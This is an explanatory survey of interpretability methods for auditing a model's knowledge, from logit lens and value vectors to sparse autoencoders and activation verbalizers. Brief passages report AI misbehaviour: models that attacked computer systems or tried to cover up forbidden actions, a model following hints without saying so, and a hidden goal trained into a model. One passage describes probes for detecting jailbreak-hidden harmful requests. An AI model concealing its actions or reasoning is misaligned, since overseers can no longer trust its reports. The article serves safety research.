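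Even in the readable layers, a word may appear in the lens output only because the prompt mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues gave models a prompt that mentioned a concept and asked them to copy an unrelated sentence. In most trials, the concept ranked first in the lens output at some point. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. An auditor who asks about a nerve agent may therefore find its name in the lens output even if the model knows nothing else about it.

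The lens also shows words associated with the text. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", the lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of related words, the lens showed most of the category within the first few items, including words the model had yet to read. When the model silently counted the 40 characters in a line, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Someone who already knows the count can pick out the right number, but someone using the lens to discover a reaction temperature would have several candidates and no way to choose between them.

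The more lists you search, the more likely you are to find a suspicious word by chance. Anthropic's results cover 25 evenly spaced layers, 14 of them in the readable range. With 25 words per list, a 100-token prompt gives 35,000 entries across those 14 layers, though many repeat. Finding one suspicious word among them is weak evidence. The audits of the two misbehaving models are more convincing because the researchers fixed the words and positions and compared the counts with those from another model.

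Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. A reader replied to his review with results from a test, planned in advance, on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the model sometimes followed hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a method that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had required. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591 (uncertainty range 0.532 to 0.659). The reader considers this no better than chance and concludes that the lens did not falsely indicate hidden behaviour. But if the score is an AUC, the whole range is slightly above chance.

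### One input at a time

A lens lists some of what is active at one position while the model processes one input. It can't show knowledge in the weights that the input doesn't activate. At about 25 directions per position, even a long prompt would reveal only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of facts that a 7-billion-parameter model could store.

An auditor may still need fewer questions with a lens than with a test. In Nanda's account of factual recall, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves what it has stored about him as soon as it reaches "Jordan", before the sentence has indicated whether it is about his sport or his city. An auditor could then enter a name and find words related to several facts without asking about each one. But the word "Chicago" would not show whether Jordan was born, lived or played there, and the auditor would still have to think of the name.

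In the line-length experiment, the number appeared only when the prompt included a request for it, so even the right text may not be enough to reveal a concept. Running a lens over a large and varied collection of text would reduce the dependence on one auditor's ideas, but it would reveal only the concepts that the collection activated. Researchers have to read the weights if they want to avoid choosing inputs altogether.

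## Reading the weights as words, without a prompt

Anyone with a copy of a model can go through all of its weights without choosing any inputs, and no current method comes closer to true enumeration. A single weight means nothing by itself, so researchers group weights into vectors and try to translate those into words. Most do this by multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with activations.

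### Feed-forward layers as memories

About two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer's layers belong to the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each of these layers as a collection of paired vectors called keys and values:

feed-forward(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *k*(1)) · *v*(1) + *f*(*x* · *k*(2)) · *v*(2) + …

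Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer, *k*(1) is the first key and *v*(1) is its value. The dot product of *x* and a key measures how well the input matches that key. The function *f* turns the dot product into a coefficient, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer then multiplies the key's value vector by this coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers often call each key-value pair a neuron.

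Suppose again that the unembedding has only two tokens, Paris = (1, 0) and Rome = (0, 1), and that a value vector is (3, 1). This vector gives Paris a score of 3 and Rome a score of 1. If the coefficient is 2, the layer adds (6, 2), and Paris still ranks first. A positive coefficient never changes the order, so anyone can compute a value vector's ranked list of tokens from the weights alone. In many newer models the coefficient can also be negative, which reverses the list, so the lowest-ranked tokens matter too.

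Geva's team studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that best matched it. Graduate students then looked for patterns in those passages and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Interpreting the keys this way required text, so the team read only the values without it.

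The researchers then compared each value's top token with the word that followed its key's best-matching passage. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, they matched 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The lower layers may use a different coordinate system from the unembedding, a problem that also affects the logit lens. Many of the matching pairs complete stock phrases, such as "in large part" and "ship of the line", rather than state facts.

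### The complete list for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 value vectors each, or 36,864 vectors in total. Each vector gives a ranked list of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so the full inventory contains about 1.85 billion scores. Keeping only the top 30 tokens of each list leaves about 1.1 million entries.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for each of 120 of these vectors and described any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another contained units such as "kg", "yards" and "pounds". Each list took 8.5 minutes on average, so examining every such vector in GPT-2 small would take more than 5,000 hours.

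Any vector has a top 30 tokens, even one made of random numbers, so the researchers mixed in random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table gives the share of top tokens, not of vectors, that the students matched to a pattern.

| | Value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 small, all patterns** | 37% | 16% |
| **GPT-2 small, patterns of meaning only** | 24.9% | 4% |
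| **16-layer Wikipedia model, all patterns** | 55.1% | 22.7% |

The random vectors probably look partly meaningful because related tokens have similar directions in the unembedding, so a vector pointing towards "coffee" also points towards "tea". People are also good at finding four related words among 30. If the real vectors produced accidental patterns as often as the random ones did, about two-fifths of all matches in GPT-2 small, and about a sixth of those based on meaning, would be false positives. The students could also easily miss a pattern that depended on specialist knowledge, as an auditor of chemical knowledge might.

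### One vector, several concepts

A single vector often mixes several concepts, and its top tokens may show only the strongest one or a mix of them all. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the concepts with a method called ROTATE. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens score far above or below all the others. In two 7-billion-parameter models, an earlier team had identified neurons that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other.

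Without running the model, ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector slightly to search for a nearby direction with higher kurtosis. It records that direction, hides the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, up to 50 times in the experiments. At 50 directions each, the value vectors of GPT-2 small would yield 1.8 million token lists.

To test the directions, the researchers had a language model describe each one and write texts that did or did not match the description. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more for 46–71% of the directions, depending on the layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens of the original vector and hid them, did no better than chance on Gemma. But the descriptions drew on passages from a text collection as well as the token lists, so the result does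 not show how well someone could understand a neuron from its weights alone.

### Attention weights

An attention head's weights also translate into words. Lv and colleagues recovered some capitals by applying one head's matrix to the embeddings of country names. Doing the same for the whole vocabulary gives a table with a row for each input token and a column for each token the head might promote. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries. Avrahamy and colleagues cite *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023), by Guy Dar and colleagues, as one of the studies that interpret attention heads in terms of the vocabulary.

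These tables leave out what the other layers do. A head in layer 9 normally reads a residual stream that eight layers have already changed, not a bare embedding, and later layers process whatever it writes.

### Following a vector through later layers

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, correct for the later layers. A vector that enters the residual stream has a direct effect on the output, which the unembedding shows. It also has indirect effects, because later layers read it and respond by adding vectors of their own. If *J*(*m*) is the Jacobian of what block *m* adds to the stream and *I* is the identity matrix, then

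Query Lens scores = *U* · (*I* + *J*(last)) · … · (*I* + *J*(next)) · *v*

Each attention or feed-forward block after the vector contributes one factor. Keeping only the *I* in every factor leaves *U* · *v*, the direct projection. The Jacobians depend on the input, so Query Lens needs some text, though not questions. Lee and colleagues measure the Jacobians on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text.

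Query Lens was applied to vectors from learned dictionaries rather than to raw weights. For one vector in the first layer of GPT-2 small, direct projection produced "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram", while Query Lens produced "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". A second version of the method finds the input tokens that would activate a given key. One such list included "food", "grocery" and "famine".

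To test whether the lists were accurate, the researchers also strengthened each vector while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. In GPT-2 small, the top 25 tokens from direct projection included 12.6% of these, and those from Query Lens included 15.2%, or fewer than four of the 25. Query Lens did much better on the input side, where its lists contained 39.3% of the tokens that most strongly activated a vector in real text, compared with 7.8% for direct projection of the keys. Near the end of Gemma 3 1B, direct projection predicted the promoted tokens better than Query Lens. Few layers remain there, and the Jacobians vary with the text, which adds noise.

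*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction for raw weights, including attention matrices, using Jacobians averaged over a set of reference prompts. Some of its lists from Mistral-7B are readable, with "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" at one end and "grade" at the other. Others are mostly fragments, such as "e", "Jun" and "Q".

In 720 tests on nine models, Cui and colleagues pushed a component's output slightly along one column of its weights and compared the real change in every token's score with the change the lens predicted. The lens got the direction right for 98% of tokens, but it was least reliable at the top and bottom of its rankings, where a reader would mainly look. Of the 32 tokens it ranked as most promoted and the 32 it ranked as most suppressed, only 41% were among the 32 that actually rose or fell most, with 21% in the earliest layers tested and 67%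 in the latest.

### Turning a model into tables of word pairs

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, split the whole computation into paths from input to output instead of reading one vector at a time. Suppose a model had two layers that simply multiplied their input by the matrices *A* and *B*. Starting from an embedding *e*, the residual stream would end up as

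*e* + *A* · *e* + *B* · (*e* + *A* · *e*) = *e* + *A* · *e* + *B* · *e* + *B* · *A* · *e*

The four terms are four paths. The first skips both layers, the next two each pass through one layer, and the last passes through both. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths.

Real layers are not linear, so adding up a layer's responses to each part of its input does not give its response to the whole input. Chen and colleagues approximate each layer's response with jets, a generalisation of the truncated Taylor series. They make a separate approximation around each part of the input, take a weighted average of these, and put whatever the approximation misses into a remainder. The paths and the remainder together reproduce the model exactly, but the remainder can be large.

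A path that skips every attention layer uses only the current token, because only attention moves information between positions. Chen and colleagues run every token in the vocabulary through such paths and record the score of every possible next token. This produces a complete table of bigrams, or pairs of consecutive tokens, without any text. Paths through one attention layer give tables of token triples, but with GPT-2's vocabulary such a table would have 127 trillion entries.

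The tables show that layers differ somewhat in function. In OLMo-7B, the path through one feed-forward layer adds "-ing" to words, while in Llama 2 7B two layers do this. Further training also changes the tables. The highest-scoring pair in Llama 2 7B is "more than". In a version trained further on Python code, the top thousand pairs include "\*\*kwargs", which is common in Python, though most of the sample that Chen and colleagues print is ordinary words such as "likewise" and "personalized".

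Chen and colleagues' most relevant result for an audit concerns toxic language. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback to behave better. On ToxiGen, a test of what models write, the toxicity score fell from 21.25 to 0. They also added up the probabilities that the bigram tables gave to pairs from a list of toxic expressions. The total fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. On the hardest of the prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the chat model scored 84%, close to the original model's 88%. They conclude that the training masked the toxic knowledge instead of erasing it.

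The prompting results support this conclusion more strongly than the tables do. The bigram total covers only the shortest paths, and training could have changed longer ones without affecting the total. To show that the total measures knowledge, someone would have to compute it for a model known to lack toxic knowledge and find it much lower. The measure also depends on a list of toxic expressions, so someone still has to decide in advance what to look for.

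### Why the lists are not lists of facts

A ranked list with "Paris" at the top omits the condition under which the model uses the vector, so a reader can't tell from it that Paris is the capital of anything. The key holds that condition, but as a direction in the residual stream, which earlier layers build from the preceding text. For example, recalling facts about Michael Jordan depends on attention first combining "Michael" with "Jordan". A bigram table has one row for "Jordan", whether the text is about the player or the country.

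The model also combines many vectors at once. When Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 pieces of new text through the Wikipedia model in their 2020 study, each layer typically used between 10% and 50% of its 4,096 pairs. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value vector in that layer. For example, if one vector gives Paris a score of 3, Rome 0 and Lyon 2, and another gives Paris 0, Rome 3 and Lyon 2, their sum ranks Lyon first, although neither vector ranks it first.

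Recall is also spread over different kinds of component. Lv and colleagues traced the recall of capitals through both attention heads and a feed-forward layer, so there may be no single vector that stores "the capital of France is Paris".

Storage capacity also suggests that facts and value vectors don't match one to one. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. At 2 bits per weight and 10 bits per fact, it could hold roughly 25 million facts, or nearly 700 for every value vector. Even if it holds only a tenth as many, each vector has to store dozens of facts, or each fact has to be stored in a combination of vectors.

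Finding a word in these lists is weak evidence that the model knows anything about it, because GPT-2 small's top-30 lists have 1.1 million places, enough for every token in the vocabulary to appear 22 times on average. Not finding a word is also weak evidence that the model knows nothing about it, because no single vector's list has to contain all the tokens of a longer name.

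## Dictionary features as a list of what a model represents

A single neuron's vector often mixes several concepts, which makes a list based on neurons hard to read. To avoid this problem, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a model's activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If every feature matched one concept and every concept had a feature, the dictionary would be an inventory of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hoped to use such an inventory to check safety properties, such as that a model will never lie.

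### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. On this account, a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once.

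Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts, spaced evenly around a circle:

bridge = (1, 0), vaccine = (−0.5, 0.87), sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only "bridge" is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves "bridge" at strength 2, which is correct. If "bridge" and "vaccine" are both active at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. This still identifies the right concepts, but at half their real strength. If all three concepts are equally active, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), so none of them is detected.

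An SAE has to learn the directions from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for each feature *i*, using a learned direction *e*(*i*) and a learned offset *b*(*i*):

*f*(*i*) = max(0, *e*(*i*) · *x* + *b*(*i*))

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths. Each feature has a second learned direction *d*(*i*), scaled here to length 1, and *c* is a constant vector:

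reconstruction = *c* + *f*(1) · *d*(1) + *f*(2) · *d*(2) + …

Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large number of activations:

loss = |*x* − reconstruction|² + λ · (*f*(1) + *f*(2) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of features for each activation, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. A newer design called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the *k* strongest features.

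### From a numbered direction to a label

Training produces numbered directions without names. Researchers label a feature much as Geva's team interpreted keys, by looking for a pattern in the passages that activate it most strongly. Because there are millions of features, they have to leave most of the labelling to a language model. One of Sonnet's features responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not to typos in ordinary English.

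Templeton and colleagues checked four feature labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fit about 1,000 of its feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the labels well, but weaker ones were less specific. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had chosen these four features because their meanings were clear, so the scores don't represent the whole dictionary.

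The researchers also changed the features' values and watched the output. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet started describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction in a way that fits the label.

The ratings measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. To show that a concept is absent, an auditor needs to know how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the feature for the bridge was the most active each time.

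### Why a feature names a concept and not a fact

Like a lens's word list, a set of active features doesn't show how the concepts are related. For a given input, each feature has only a strength, and a sum of features has no order.

A large dictionary could contain a feature as specific as "Paris as the capital of France". Its label would still describe only the texts that activate the feature, and wouldn't show whether the model treats the claim as true or could output it unprompted.

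The example passages can also make a feature look more informative than it is. One passage for Sonnet's Rwanda feature mentions that the country exported 250 million dollars' worth of coltan, a metal ore, in one year. That figure comes from the text collection, so the passage doesn't show that Sonnet knows it.

Some features are closer to skills. One activates in code on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that do so only by calling another function. When the researchers forced this feature on, Sonnet treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and gave the answer 3. The model clearly represents addition, but the feature doesn't show how well the model can add.

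Sonnet's dictionaries also contain features related to producing biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The same applies to weapons, since a model needs some representation of biological weapons to recognise and refuse requests about them.

### The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet

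The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

To find out how many of the model's concepts the dictionary features covered, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five strongest features on the last token. Sonnet labeled each feature based on the texts that activated it. A person then judged whether any of the labels referred specifically to the concept. The label "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

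When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32, even though this information is public and fairly well known.

The exact figure depends on the test. A borough's feature could have been the sixth strongest, or its label could have been too vague to count. But the test is possible only because anyone can look up the boroughs. Asking the model also did better than searching the dictionary.

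### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common names usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below

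1 / (number of live features)

For the largest dictionary, this is 1 in 12 million, or about 83 mentions per billion tokens. The same calculation for the other two gives the following thresholds:

| Dictionary | Live features | Even chance of a feature at slightly below |
|---|---|---|
| **1 million** | 1.03 million | 970 mentions per billion tokens |
| **4 million** | 2.7 million | 370 mentions per billion tokens |
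| **34 million** | 12 million | 83 mentions per billion tokens |

The researchers speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item in a collection is roughly 1/*n* as common as the most common one. If a dictionary had one feature for each of the *N* most common concepts, the frequency of the rarest would be proportional to 1/*N*.

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, 83 times as many as the largest one had. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, so that each rare concept appears often enough for the SAE to learn it. Training compute rises with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would be about 7,000 times as high. Even this estimate assumes that the share of dead features stays at 65%, although it rose with each larger dictionary.

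The number of live features is approximate. A feature that activates once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so the count may treat some rare but working features as dead. The researchers also could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's is what matters, because the two were very similar. If it is frequency in the SAE's data, training an SAE on chemistry texts might give an auditor better coverage of chemistry.

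A concept may be present in the activations even if it has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can combine several general features to refer to something specific. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An auditor who searches the feature labels for a nerve agent and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept or facts about it.

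### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so up to 35% was missing from the reconstructions. Joshua Engels and colleagues call the missing part the "dark matter" of SAEs. It could contain concepts the dictionary lacks, or structure that a sum of directions can't capture.

The share of variance is a poor guide to how much knowledge is missing. In the J-space experiments, a part of the activation with little of the variance strongly affected the answers. Another measure of the loss is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that a single SAE of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda agreed with the general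 point but replied that converting the loss into computing power is hard to do well.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than real activations, but it is the only kind for which the true features are known. Sonnet's dictionaries could in principle have explained 65% of the variance while missing most of what the model represents.

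All three of Sonnet's dictionaries also covered just one layer, halfway through the model. Anything the model represents only in earlier or later layers is missing from them.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary adds new concepts and also divides a smaller one's features into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The smallest of Sonnet's dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The new concepts included a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Because of splitting, 12 million live features don't represent 12 million separate concepts, and no dictionary size gives the correct count. Researchers have also trained an SAE on another SAE's features and broken them down further.

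Splitting mostly affects the length of the list, whereas absorption makes its labels unreliable. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature should also be active on "lion", but it may not be, because the specific feature is active in its place.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular and the activation contains both at strength 1. Using two features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" feature that points halfway between them can produce the same activation at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by using the single feature, and the "starts with L" feature doesn't activate on "lion", even though its label implies that it should.

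Even a well-labelled feature for toxic chemicals might therefore fail to activate on the one chemical an auditor most needs to detect. Newer designs reduce this problem. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes together, seem to have made substantial progress on it.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to make the average similarity within pairs as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

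SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Its closest match in the other dictionary activated on fragments of longer words. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find. Combining several runs helps, but the number of features unique to one SAE fell only slowly as Paulo and Belrose added more SAEs.

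Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small SAEs of this kind on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Longer training increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list, because a complete list needs a larger dictionary under the frequency rule. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model really uses.

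Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that, across many models, layers and types of SAE, the features that recur between seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

They also found that different seeds often describe the same small region of the activation space in different ways. Similarly, one person can describe every position on a flat map by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and south-east. Two dictionaries can likewise disagree about individual features while capturing the same information. This makes seed dependence less worrying for studies of how a model works overall. It helps less with an inventory, because the entries are the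 individual features and an auditor most wants to find the rare ones.

### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing about the world, so every entry on a list of what it knows would be a false positive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks to test SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and others were random throughout.

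A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the label alone, whether those tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the labels for random networks did about as well as those for trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. The labels then did little better than chance.

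The control result may arise because the word "percent" always starts from the same vector, even in a random network, and the random layers preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to find it. The label "the word *percent*" is then accurate, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned. A high average score for the labels therefore doesn't show that a dictionary lists what a network knows.

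Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random networks did differ in how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract ideas, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of models trained on chess games had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features are hard to explain as leftovers from the input, since they respond to an idea in many forms and change the model's behaviour in a matching way. Dictionaries do contain real concepts, but a readable label isn't enough to identify them.

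Averages can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that the usual method scores a random selection of features and counts each one equally, so a dictionary can score well even if its most frequently active features are hard to interpret. They also observe that the features that become active on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to match crisp explanations.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

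Smith and colleagues had worked extensively on SAEs, and in 2025 they published a test of whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained several detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on prompts from other sources and on jailbreaks left out of the training data.

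A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Linear probes also did worse when the researchers trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is the most damaging result for an inventory, because the dictionary had no single feature for harmful intent, a concept an auditor would look for, even though the model's activations contained enough information to recognise it. Smith and colleagues don't know whether the SAE failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no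 single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many others.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as a closing bracket, which the probes might otherwise have relied on. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented in the same year, found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. Its SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results.

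Unlike a linear probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find concepts that nobody has thought of. The comparison with probes doesn't test this advantage. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind still call SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody specified in advance. Their examples include a model's representations of whether it knows facts about a person or thing, its unstated plans, and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The first could help an auditor, since a sign that the model recognises a name would show where to ask more questions. The team recommends building a dataset instead when researchers can already specify the concept.

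### Two laboratories change their priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also explains why the team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct activations. In hindsight, they could not say what a better score meant, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. They learned much more from practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. A near-complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already helped with safety work. They therefore reduced their work on SAEs and chose to measure new methods by concrete tasks. They don't rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time, and they disagree among themselves about how much effort it deserves.

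Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but describing activations in sentences was proving tractable.

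Lindsey's other reasons concern the models. Newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs may reveal less of what they are doing. Some have also misbehaved in real use, for example by attacking computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing at the time. Answering questions about particular events like these doesn't require a complete list of features.

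Neither laboratory has abandoned dictionaries. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and describes a new version that averages activations over a whole conversation turn.

Some researchers have instead become more optimistic about complete decomposition without SAEs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons. In his view, early image models had design flaws, and researchers' tools were too weak to show what the neurons had in common. He gives the example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which looks like a random mixture to anyone who hasn't followed its development.

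Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. From preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also concludes that neurons can be described concisely. This conflicts with Templeton and colleagues' finding that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were much harder to interpret than SAE features. The models and labelling tools differ, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one role.

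If he is right, researchers could list a model's neurons without training a dictionary, and the list would not depend on an SAE's seed or size. They would still have to label each neuron from examples, and a neuron that responds to many kinds of car doesn't show which of them the model can tell apart.

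## Translating activations into sentences

A sentence such as "Spiders have eight legs" has a subject, a relation and an object, so it shows how its concepts are related, unlike a lens's word list or a dictionary's labels. A sentence can also be negative or hypothetical. If researchers could translate activations into accurate sentences, they could list facts as well as concepts.

Researchers try to translate activations into sentences by giving an activation to a language model, called an activation verbalizer, which writes about it. This creates a new source of false positives, because a language model writes fluent sentences whatever it receives and can fill them with its own knowledge.

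### Patchscopes

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary model as the verbalizer, without extra training. They run the model on one prompt and copy the activation at a chosen token and layer. Then they run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's activation with the copy. In a summary of *Patchscopes*, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give an example of a second prompt that starts "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with the placeholder "x". The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied activation represents.

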